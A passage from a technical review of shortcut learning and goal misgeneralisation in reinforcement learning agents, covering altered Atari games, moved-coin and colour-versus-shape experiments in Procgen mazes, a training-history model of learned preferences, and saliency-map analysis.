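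This is unusually good evidence for a shortcut. The same paper cites *HackAtari* (2024), which introduced 50 such edits to 16 Atari games and found that pixel agents trained directly on the altered versions of Pong do as well as in the original, so the altered games are not hard to learn. However, the readable decision trees and the successful repair belong to the object-centric agents, and the shortcut in pixel agents is only inferred from how they fail.

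It is less clear why blacking out the background helped, because the agent could still copy the opponent's paddle. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues suggest that networks learn to rely on whichever feature is easiest to extract, and that masking the background, together with the local focus of convolutional filters, makes them more likely to rely on the ball, which touches the agent's paddle. They do not test this explanation separately.

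### Easier versions of seventeen games

A drop in score after a change is weak evidence if the change made the game harder. The Pong test avoids this problem by making the game easier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, by Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, applies the same idea to 17 games. It uses an extended version of HackAtari to make 32 variations, most of them intended to simplify the game or to change something that should not matter, such as a colour. Each agent trained only on the original game, using one of six methods: DQN, three of its relatives (C51, i-DQN and M-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, after which the IMPALA-CNN network is named.

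To compare games with very different scores, the researchers used a relative measure that subtracts the score of random play:

$$\text{performance change} = \frac{M_{\text{modified}} - M_{\text{original}}}{|M_{\text{original}}|}$$

Here $M$, the agent's margin over random play, is its score minus the score of random play in the same version of the game. For example, the PPO agent scored 18 in ordinary Pong and −15 against the lazy enemy, and random play scored −20.6 in both. $M$ therefore fell from 38.6 to 5.6, a change of −85%.

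A study with human players checked whether the variations were easier, using one variation of each of 15 games. Of the 160 people who completed it, the researchers kept 128, excluding those who stopped playing or had technical trouble. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 with their scores recorded, and then played the variation for 15. Their average score was higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. It fell slightly in Bank Heist and by about a third in Ms. Pac-Man.

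The table shows ten of these variations, with the score on the original game before the arrow and the score on the variation after it.

| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | SCoBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes after each return | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | 16 → 17 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 30 → 41 |
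| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 293 → 0 |
| Frostbite: ice floes in an easy layout | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,931 → 70 |
| Breakout: red paddle and ball | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 21 → 21 |
| Boxing: red player | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 51 → 51 |
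| Space Invaders: shields shifted by three | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 335 → 266 |
| Star Gunner: no mountains | 2,436 → 2,937 | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 11,550 → 11,250 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 3,620 → 90 |

On the performance-change measure, DQN fell by more than half on 14 of the 15 variations that people also played, PPO on 13 and IMPALA on 10. Bowling should count for little, because the agents had been no better than random play, or only slightly better, in the original game. Their raw scores rose in the variation, but the score of random play rose more. Without Bowling, the counts are 13, 12 and 9 out of 14, which is still striking because most people found these games easier.

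SCoBots fell by more than half on only five of the 15, the fewest of these agents, but their scores on the original games were often much lower. In Breakout they scored 21 where the PPO agent scored 391, and in Kangaroo they scored zero in both versions. The drop should be read alongside the starting score, because an agent that plays poorly in the original game has few points to lose.

The comparison with people also varies by game. In Pong, novices with half an hour's practice scored −12 against the lazy enemy. The DQN and PPO agents scored −15, so they played about as well as the novices even after their scores had collapsed. In Kangaroo and Frostbite, people did far better than any of the agents after the change.

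Different changes hurt different agents. IMPALA lost only three points against the lazy enemy in Pong, so agents don't always learn the Pong shortcut. Shifting the shields in Space Invaders by one position cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314, and shifting them by three cut it to 475, while PPO's score barely changed. A few agents scored higher when a change made the game easier. In another Star Gunner variation, where the flying enemies stood still, IMPALA's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000 and DQN's from about 59,000 to 235,000.

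### Replacing pixels with objects

Object-centric agents help separate visual failures from other failures, because their input can leave out visual changes entirely. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues built several types of input that lie between the full picture and a list of coordinates. *Object masks* black out the background and leave the objects unchanged. *Binary masks* replace each object with a plain white rectangle. Two other types also show what kind of object each rectangle represents, one by its shade and the other by putting each kind in a separate image.

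The 2025 HackAtari study tested agents with these inputs on the same variations. With binary masks, recolouring had almost no effect on the agent's scores. It scored 96 in Boxing with either colour of player, and its Breakout score went from 259 to 256 when the paddle and ball were red. In River Raid, its score stayed near 7,900 when the game's colours changed, while the pixel agent's score fell from 16,186 to 368, which is worse than random play. Object masks, which keep each object's shade, only partly protected the agent in Breakout, where its score fell from 216 to 99.

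The mask removed colour before the input reached the network, so these results don't show that the agents had learned to disregard it. They do show that the pixel agents' problem lies in finding the player, since an agent trained by the same method can play Boxing well with a red player when the mask already marks where the player is.

Agents with masks still failed some tests that changed the way a game works. The binary-mask agent's score in Kangaroo fell from 8,425 to 0 without monkeys and coconuts, and agents with every kind of mask scored 0 in Bank Heist when police cars replaced two of the banks. When the two boxers swapped sides, the pixel agent's score fell from 99 to 57, while the binary-mask agent's fell from 96 to −65. The masks gave agents clean information about the objects, but the agents had still learned a policy that suited the objects' usual arrangement.

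River Raid is an example of how removing information can create a new shortcut. The player flies a jet along a river and loses it if it touches a bank. In experiments by Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, agents given object masks that hid the river scored 7,939, about the same as the 7,849 of agents that saw everything. The researchers then straightened the river but left the other objects where they would normally appear. The agents that saw everything dropped to 6,689, and the masked agents dropped to 2,904. The masked agents had presumably learned to steer by the objects, whose positions normally follow the river's course, which would explain why they scored well until the objects no longer marked a safe path.

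### The same tests in rebuilt games

HackAtari overwrites values in the memory of an emulated Atari console. This limits most of its edits to switching things off, and an edit might put the game into an abnormal state that no player would notice but that disrupts a network. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by rewriting 45 Atari games from scratch, so that experimenters can change the rules in the source code. In Kangaroo, for example, they can move the ladders or penalise the player for throwing punches. The rewritten games also run much faster. Training a PPO agent from pixels for 100 million steps takes less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

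The researchers trained PPO agents on 15 of the rebuilt games for 10 million steps each and tested them on modified versions without further training. Performance fell for most combinations of game and modification, including ones that simplified the game or changed only its appearance. It improved for a few. Agents also developed the same shortcuts as in the original games; the named examples are Kangaroo and Bank Heist. The work comes from the same research group as HackAtari, but the game code is new and the agents trained on it from the start, so faults in the memory edits cannot be the general explanation for the earlier drops.

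The test may exaggerate the drops because the agents always took the action they rated highest. The same rule made Keshari's agents score below random play on new levels of Miner. An agent that freezes on a changed screen may be repeating one useless action. Witty and colleagues' motionless Amidar player seems to fit this explanation, although they did not test it.

*JAXtari* also mentions that a policy trained on the original games can't be transferred directly to the rebuilt ones, because small differences in implementation, which weren't designed to expose a shortcut, are enough to break it. If an agent fails in a copy of its own game that a person would take for the original, its failure in a deliberately altered game may also come from some small unfamiliar detail rather than the feature the experimenter had in mind.

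### Easier, but also unfamiliar

The argument from simplified games is that an agent which had learned the task would do at least as well on an easier variation, so an agent that does worse had not learned the task and was relying on a shortcut. The human scores support the premise that the variations are easier in 13 of the 15 cases. The conclusion that the agent relied on a shortcut is less certain, because every variation is also new to the agent, and a network may respond badly to new input whatever it had learned to rely on.

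People are a poor guide to how much this matters. They already know what balls, cars and roads are, so they still recognise a ball when it is red. The participants also read a description of each game's aim and scoring, which no agent received. They kept learning during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents' weights were frozen, and they always played the variation last, so some of their improvement may be due to practice. Witty and colleagues' benchmark agents are a better control because they show what the same learning method can achieve in the changed game without a lifetime of experience with objects.

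How well a variation answers the objection depends on what it changes, and recolouring is the weakest answer. When the paddle and ball in Breakout turn red, they appear as a different shade of grey in the pixel agents' greyscale input, and performance most likely collapses because the network no longer detects them. Recolouring all the blocks had no such effect on PPO, whose score went from 391 to 413. The agent may well have been using the ball's position, as it should, but through a detector tuned to one shade. Such a failure of robustness is serious for anybody who wants to deploy the agent, but it differs from steering by the wrong object.

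Variations that change the rules or the scoring have another weakness, because a lower score may not mean that the agent misunderstood the original game. In one version of River Raid, the player loses 80 points for shooting a fuel depot instead of gaining 20. PPO's score dropped from 16,186 to 7,972, but even an agent that understood the original game perfectly would keep shooting the depots, because the penalty was not part of its training. The variation of Bank Heist with extra police cars also changes the points for a robbery, and people did slightly worse on it. The Ms. Pac-Man variation puts the player in a different maze, which people also found harder, so it is closer to a test on unseen levels than to a simplification. *JAXtari* notes that some modifications change the objective or the best policy, and recommends reporting visual changes, rule changes, reward changes and simplifications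 separately.

Kangaroo and Seaquest are more informative, though the failures they reveal are not quite shortcuts. In Kangaroo, the player's goal is to climb to the top and rescue a baby kangaroo, but an agent can also collect points by punching monkeys on the lowest floor. Without monkeys, DQN, PPO and IMPALA all scored close to zero. Unfamiliar pixels are an unlikely cause, because the binary-mask agent's score collapsed too. The simpler explanation is that these agents earned their points from the monkeys and had never learned to climb. Seaquest without enemies is similar, because there is nothing left to shoot and the player has to earn points by rescuing divers. In both games, the agents learned behaviour that was directly rewarded, so the fault is closer to reward hacking than to reliance on a feature that merely correlated with reward.

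The strongest variations rearrange familiar things. In Amidar, filled segments appear on the board a few seconds into any normal game, so only the combination of a filled segment and a player at the start is new. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the stationary cars look the same as the moving ones. DQN, C51 and i-DQN scored nothing or next to nothing when all the cars stopped. In another variation, where the cars stop at the edge of the screen, C51 improved from 32 to 34, PPO from 31 to 39 and M-DQN from 34 to 40, so relying on the cars' movement can't explain C51's failure in the first variation. IMPALA showed the reverse pattern, scoring 35 in the first variation and only 11 in the second. The agents failed on particular arrangements of stopped cars, and the arrangement differed between agents, so no single shortcut explains the drop in scores.

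The shortcut explanation is most convincing for Pong because it predicts more than a low score. If an agent copies the opponent's paddle, its own paddle should stop at the height where the opponent's froze, and it should still return balls that fly level but miss those that fly at an angle. An agent that failed only because the screen looked unusual would not be expected to show this pattern. Recording the paddle's position on each shot would test the explanation directly on pixel agents.

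## Tests that pull apart features that went together in training

In Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle move together because of how the game is programmed, and researchers noticed this only after agents had exploited it. Experimenters can also create such a correlation deliberately. They keep two features together throughout training, then separate them in the test so that the agent has to follow one or the other. If the agent still plays competently, its choice shows which feature it was following. The simplest example is the training corridor where the coin always lies at the right-hand wall.

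Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built four experiments of this kind from Procgen games. They studied *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably, but towards something other than what earned reward in training. "Goal" here describes only behaviour, so an agent can misgeneralise in this sense without any explicit goal stored in its network.

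### The moved coin

The first experiment used CoinRun, where the coin normally lies at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents with an IMPALA-type network on 100,000 levels, far more than such agents need to do well on new levels of the ordinary game. The researchers then put the coin in a random accessible place. The agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles.

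An agent that runs right will touch some coins by accident. To find out how many, the researchers calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin may have influenced them slightly, although the usual summary is that the agent ignores it.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with memory and ten seeds. Their agents earned nearly identical rewards whether or not the coin was visible, which is cleaner evidence that they ignored it. The two teams' methods differ in several ways, and neither investigated why the results differ.

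A third version of the test shows that a raw score can be misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that their *CoinRun* agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, while a simple policy that switched at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. They think the 3.63-point difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Their baseline cannot confirm this, because the random policy lacks that skill and also ignores the coin. The invisible-coin test is a better control because it removes only the coin and keeps the agent's skills the same. As further evidence that their agent was not seeking the coin, Armstrong and colleagues report that in one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

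### The wall, or simply the right

An agent that runs past the coin may have learned to go right or to head for the tall wall at the end of the level. To test which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time.

The agent's value estimates followed a different feature from its actions. A PPO agent has an *actor*, which picks actions, and a *critic*, which estimates value. In these agents, the two shared convolutional layers. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference. In a typical episode with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, yet the agent kept going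 through it.

The actor had learned to move right, and the critic had learned to predict reward near the wall. The two can differ because PPO uses the critic only during training, to judge actions, and no training level had anything beyond the wall to reveal the difference. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from its value estimates would have concluded that it was trying to reach the wall, and would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

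### Corners, keys and partners

An agent in a maze can also learn to go to a particular location instead of the target. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the top right corner.

In Langosco and colleagues' game of keys and chests, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Keys are therefore a means to reward and not just a feature that accompanies it. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it always made sense to pick up another key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its own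 inventory at the top of the screen. The researchers suggest that the agent may learn to pursue keys more easily because it comes across them more often than it earns reward.

An agent can also learn a wrong goal that lies partway between two clear alternatives. In a grid game by Shah and colleagues, the agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it, and a shield destroys one monster. The researchers trained some agents on episodes of only 25 steps, in which monsters are almost always present and shields are worth collecting. In test episodes of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. Because they still collected some apples, their behaviour fell between "always prefer shields" and the intended "prefer shields while there are monsters". Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which include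 monster-free periods, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

Most of these experiments were designed to produce the failure, so they do not show how common it is, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. One of their examples was not designed to produce it. An existing agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world, often alongside a partner that knew the order. When paired with a partner that always chose wrong spheres, the agent kept following it despite repeated penalties. The agent's input included the reward it had just received, so it had the information it needed to stop.

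### Asking about each component

The agent with the bad partner did far worse than one acting at random, which was possible only because it was good at crossing obstacles and tracking another player. When Shah and colleagues instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck in one spot and lost much less reward.

Some components of an agent can therefore generalise while others are narrow, so each has to be assessed separately. The CoinRun agent's handling of obstacles generalises to unseen levels, but its choice of destination and its value estimate each rely on a different shortcut. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation requires some skills that generalise, and therefore varied training, because an agent trained on too little variety memorises action sequences and simply fails when something changes.

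To separate a competent agent with the wrong goal from an agent that has broken down, they offer a formal definition. It compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. One is that a goal-directed agent produced it, and the other is that a mere "device" did, meaning a fixed rule for reacting to inputs:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

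The first sum runs over possible reward functions $R$, and the second over possible devices $d$. The weights $\eta$ are prior probabilities. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its test trajectories.

Langosco and colleagues computed both quantities in a 20-by-20 grid. Each possible reward function gave reward for reaching one square, and a device's only input was the type of square in front of it. A lower number in the middle columns means a better explanation.

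| Behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random until it meets a familiar path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition sorts the four cases correctly, but the researchers generated these trajectories by rule rather than taking them from trained networks. In a game like CoinRun, the sums are too large to compute, and nobody knows what prior to put on possible goals. The classification may also depend on the devices' inputs, since a device that received its own coordinates could represent "go to the corner" as a plain reaction.

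Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test environment. They provisionally count a network as capable of a task if a little further training would make it good at that task. The agent stuck at the right-hand wall with the coin behind it had rarely, if ever, needed to go back to the left for a reward, so it may lack the skill to reach the coin as well as the goal of doing so. Briefly retraining it with rewards for moved coins would help show whether it has the skill.

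Some reported cases meet neither definition. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents agents whose policy is a small decision tree. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, explains that PPO trains the tree directly, so the tree that a person reads is the policy that acts. In a grid world with a fixed target and fixed lava, a person reading the tree could see the agent's shortcut before any test revealed it. The agent got stuck when the target or the lava moved. The 2024 paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, but it is better described as a capability failure, because an agent that gets stuck isn't competently pursuing any goal.

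### How much variety is enough

Varying the coin's position in training changes which goal the agent learns, and a small amount of variation can have a large effect. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it far less often in the test, and less often still when the share was larger. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. The maze game required more variation. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Neither study explains why the two games differ.

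The 2% figure isn't a general threshold. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three grid games, varying the share of *distinguishing* levels, where pursuing the substitute goal (the proxy) can cost the agent true reward. Ordinary training needed about 10% of such levels in a game with cheese in the corner and in a version of keys and chests, but only 1% in a game where the cheese usually sat on a dish that the agent could mistake for the target.

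They also prove that training can end with a policy that pursues the proxy if counterexamples are rare enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing, and training stops once the average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so it loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can stop at that policy. The theorem does not establish how likely this is.

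The proposed remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has most to gain. The *regret* of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ is the return it gives up compared with the best policy:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese has moved, so a program that looks for high-regret levels will use those levels more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on any mix of levels, if the agent can observe which level it is in.

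In the corner game, every regret-based method tested worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The best method worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it used a solver to calculate the best possible return for each level. When regret was estimated from past play instead, the same method did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests, because the agent had rarely achieved a high return on the distinguishing levels.

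All of this requires levels that separate the coin from the right-hand end and give correct rewards. Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without the rewards. Their proprietary algorithm compared unrewarded images from moved-coin levels with the training images and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person then chose between them, and an agent trained on the chosen one got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) explores another option in CoinRun, in which the agent asks an expert for help when a situation looks unfamiliar.

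### Colour against shape

In the last of their four experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so the agent could not rely on position. They then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. This was a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and training did not distinguish between those goals.

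Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to test whether such networks prefer colour to shape, as the original test seemed to suggest. They first found a flaw in that test. The game shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent receives it. In the levels they sampled, this erased the line completely in about half, but erased the gem in only about 20%. Some of the agent's apparent choices between the line and the gem were therefore made when only the gem was visible.

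They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible. In a separate test with one object made invisible, an agent heading for the other still stepped on it about 20% of the time, so they counted an 80% choice rate as a full preference. Most of their first 100 agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The erased lines had therefore weakened the original evidence but didn't fully explain the preference.

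When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem, although the agents differed only in their seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this to how the image is encoded. A network receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a high value in both red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either channel. On a black background, a green line looks exactly like the training line in the green channel and is invisible in the red one. An agent that relies on the green channel should go to the green line, and one that relies on the red channel should go to the yellow gem.

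A further test supports this account. With black backgrounds, agents trained on the yellow line split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line. Their choice in this test predicted a little over half of the variation in their choice between the yellow gem and the red line ($R^2 = 0.56$). But agents trained on a red line against black could detect it only through the red channel, where a yellow line looks identical, so they should all have preferred a yellow line to a red gem. Instead they split about evenly, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek have no explanation for this. Some other oddities appeared in only one run out of 512, such as a capable agent, trained on white lines, that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

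Brown and Young found the opposite about colour in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their agents learned to reach an object of one colour and one shape in small mazes. In tests with two objects, shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the most influence and black the least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

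Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. The original test favoured the yellow gem over the red line, because the gem matches the yellow line in two colour channels and the red line matches it in only one. Brown and Young used pure red, blue and green, which do not overlap in this way, and drew each object large enough to see. The choice of shapes also matters, since their agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, but their agent trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red things. The two earlier studies used IMPALA-type networks, while the later one used a network like Nature-CNN.

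The background may matter too, though nobody has tested this. On a black background, an object shows up only in the channels of its own colour. Brown and Young must have used a lighter floor, since their agents could find black objects. On a white floor, a red cross and a blue cross would both leave the same dark cross in the green channel, which would make it easy for a network to recognise a shape it had learned in one colour when it appeared in another. Until somebody varies these factors one at a time, it isn't safe to conclude that networks generally follow either colour or shape.

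### Goals that outlast their training

Brown and Young were mainly interested in how an agent's whole training history shapes what it pursues. Their main analysis covers 108 agents. Twelve of these each trained on a single goal, a different pairing of one of three colours with one of four shapes. Eight copies of each agent then trained on a second goal, different for each copy, which gave 96 more agents. Each stage lasted three million steps of PPO.

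The researchers tested every agent on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, which included one colour and two shapes that no agent had been trained to pursue. For each pair, they ran 100 episodes and recorded which object the agent reached first, if any. They then gave each object an Elo score, as in chess ratings, so that the probability of choosing object $A$ over object $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

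$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

Such scores can fit only if an agent's preferences are roughly consistent. No ranking fits an agent that prefers crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in the remaining quarter with an average accuracy of 89.73%. This figure excludes near-ties and covers a larger set of about 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The consistency is notable because reward in training never depended on how an agent chose between two unfamiliar objects.

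Agents kept preferences they had learned from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds, as well as crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, training on the second strengthened the preference for that feature and added little preference for the new one. For example, training on a red cross after a red diamond strengthened the preference for red, but produced a much weaker preference for crosses than training on the red cross alone. The order of two such goals could therefore affect what the agent ended up pursuing.

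### Predicting preferences from training history

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young introduce *latent policy gradients*, a method that simulates training using ten numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million weights.

1. Describe each object by a list $\phi$ of ten zeros and ones, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a one for "red" and a one for "cross".
2. Represent the agent by ten latent variables $w$, all starting at the same value $w_0$. The value of an object is $v = \phi \cdot S w$. The matrix $S$ sets how readily each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another.
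3. Simulate a training stage with goal $g$. The modelled agent reaches the goal with probability $\Pi = 1/(1+e^{-v_g})$ and otherwise reaches nothing. Adjust $w$ by 100 small steps that increase the objective
$$J = \Pi + \lambda\, h(\Pi), \qquad h(\Pi) = -\Pi\log\Pi - (1-\Pi)\log(1-\Pi)$$
The entropy term $h$ is largest when the outcome is uncertain, so it keeps $\Pi$ from approaching 1.
4. For a second stage, start from the $w$ that the first stage produced and repeat with the new goal.
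5. Predict a test between objects $a$ and $b$ by making the probabilities of reaching $a$, $b$ and neither proportional to $e^{v_a}$, $e^{v_b}$ and 1.
6. Compare the predictions with what the real agents did, and adjust $S$, $\lambda$ and $w_0$ to reduce the difference. These amount to 57 numbers, shared by all 298 agents.

The direction of each step in the simulated training explains why early goals persist. When there is only one object, the gradient is

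$$\nabla_w J = (1 - \lambda v_g)\,\Pi(1-\Pi)\,S^{\top}\phi_g$$

Every step is along the single direction $S^{\top}\phi_g$, and the steps stop when $v_g = 1/\lambda$. A new stage changes $w$ just enough to give the new goal that value, and leaves the components of $w$ perpendicular to that direction unchanged. If the new goal already has some value, because it is red and the agent already pursues red things, $w$ changes less and the new shape gains less value. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking, and the method resembles a classic model of conditioning that predicts it.

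The fitted numbers also show why the contest between colour and shape has no single winner. If $w$ starts at zero, training on goal $g$ gives any other object $\phi'$ the value

$$v' = \frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{\phi' \cdot SS^{\top}\phi_g}{\phi_g \cdot SS^{\top}\phi_g}$$

The diagonal entries of $SS^{\top}$, which measure each feature's own strength, are 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for both plus and ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. With the fitted $\lambda$ of 0.698, training on a red cross gives a blue cross a value of about 0.90 and a red diamond about 0.42. The model predicts that the agent will reach the blue cross first in 49% of episodes, the red diamond in 31% and neither in 20%. But after training on a red diamond, a blue diamond and a red cross both have values of about 0.60, so the model predicts a tie between shape and colour.

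Brown and Young compared the method with simpler versions of it. The table gives the average KL divergence between predicted and observed outcomes (lower is better). For the last column, they fitted each model to agents with one training stage and tested it on agents with two.

| Model | All agents | One stage to two |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
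| No effect of one feature on another | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| All outcomes equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The model that uses only the last stage does much worse than the full method, which confirms that earlier goals matter. Their order matters much less, since a model that ignores it does almost as well across all agents. The full method's error is also fairly close to 0.125, the lowest possible for any model that adds separate values for colour and shape.

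Each agent had only one seed. Brown and Young acknowledge this but argue that the many similar training histories partly make up for it. Their averages across agents are therefore more trustworthy than any single agent's preferences. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's runs show that agents trained the same way can prefer different things, so some of the remaining error may be variation between seeds, which no model based on training history alone could predict.

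## Saliency maps and pictures of learned features

A test on altered levels works only if somebody has already thought of the shortcut the agent might be using, such as "go right" in CoinRun. A saliency map is computed from the network without such a guess, so it might reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected.

### Blurring the screen patch by patch

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time and measuring how much the output changed. The blurred frame is

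$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot \big(1 - M(i,j)\big) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

Here $I_t$ is the frame at time $t$, $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of it, and $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The mask $M(i,j)$ is close to 1 at the chosen pixel and fades towards 0 around it, so the blur affects only that neighbourhood. In Pong, a blur over the ball smears it out and makes its position less certain. The saliency of the patch is

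$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \right\rVert^2$$

where $\pi_u$ stands for the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into action probabilities. $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the last frame blurred at $(i,j)$. Repeating the calculation at every fifth pixel gives a map for the policy. Replacing the logits with the value estimate gives a separate map for the critic. Other methods use the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, or mask a whole object at a time.

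Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent won over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But as the ball approached, the saliency map was bright on the agent's own paddle and almost nowhere else, even on the ball. They concluded that the agent exploited a predictable opponent with a precise series of actions. This is plausible, but they did not alter the opponent to check. The network also had a memory, and the blur used to make the map affected only the current frame, so the agent could have worked out the ball's path from earlier frames.

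### From a bright patch to a testable claim

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to make claims about agents, with 46 claims in total. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver and "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

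Atrey and colleagues proposed a standard form for claims based on saliency maps: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. If the claim is true, changing the game while preserving the relevant facts about those objects should leave the saliency pattern much the same. They made these changes in Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games that let an experimenter set the game's state. The game then draws a valid screen, whereas a blur produces an image that the game could never show. They tested three claims on agents trained with A2C, an actor-critic method related to PPO.

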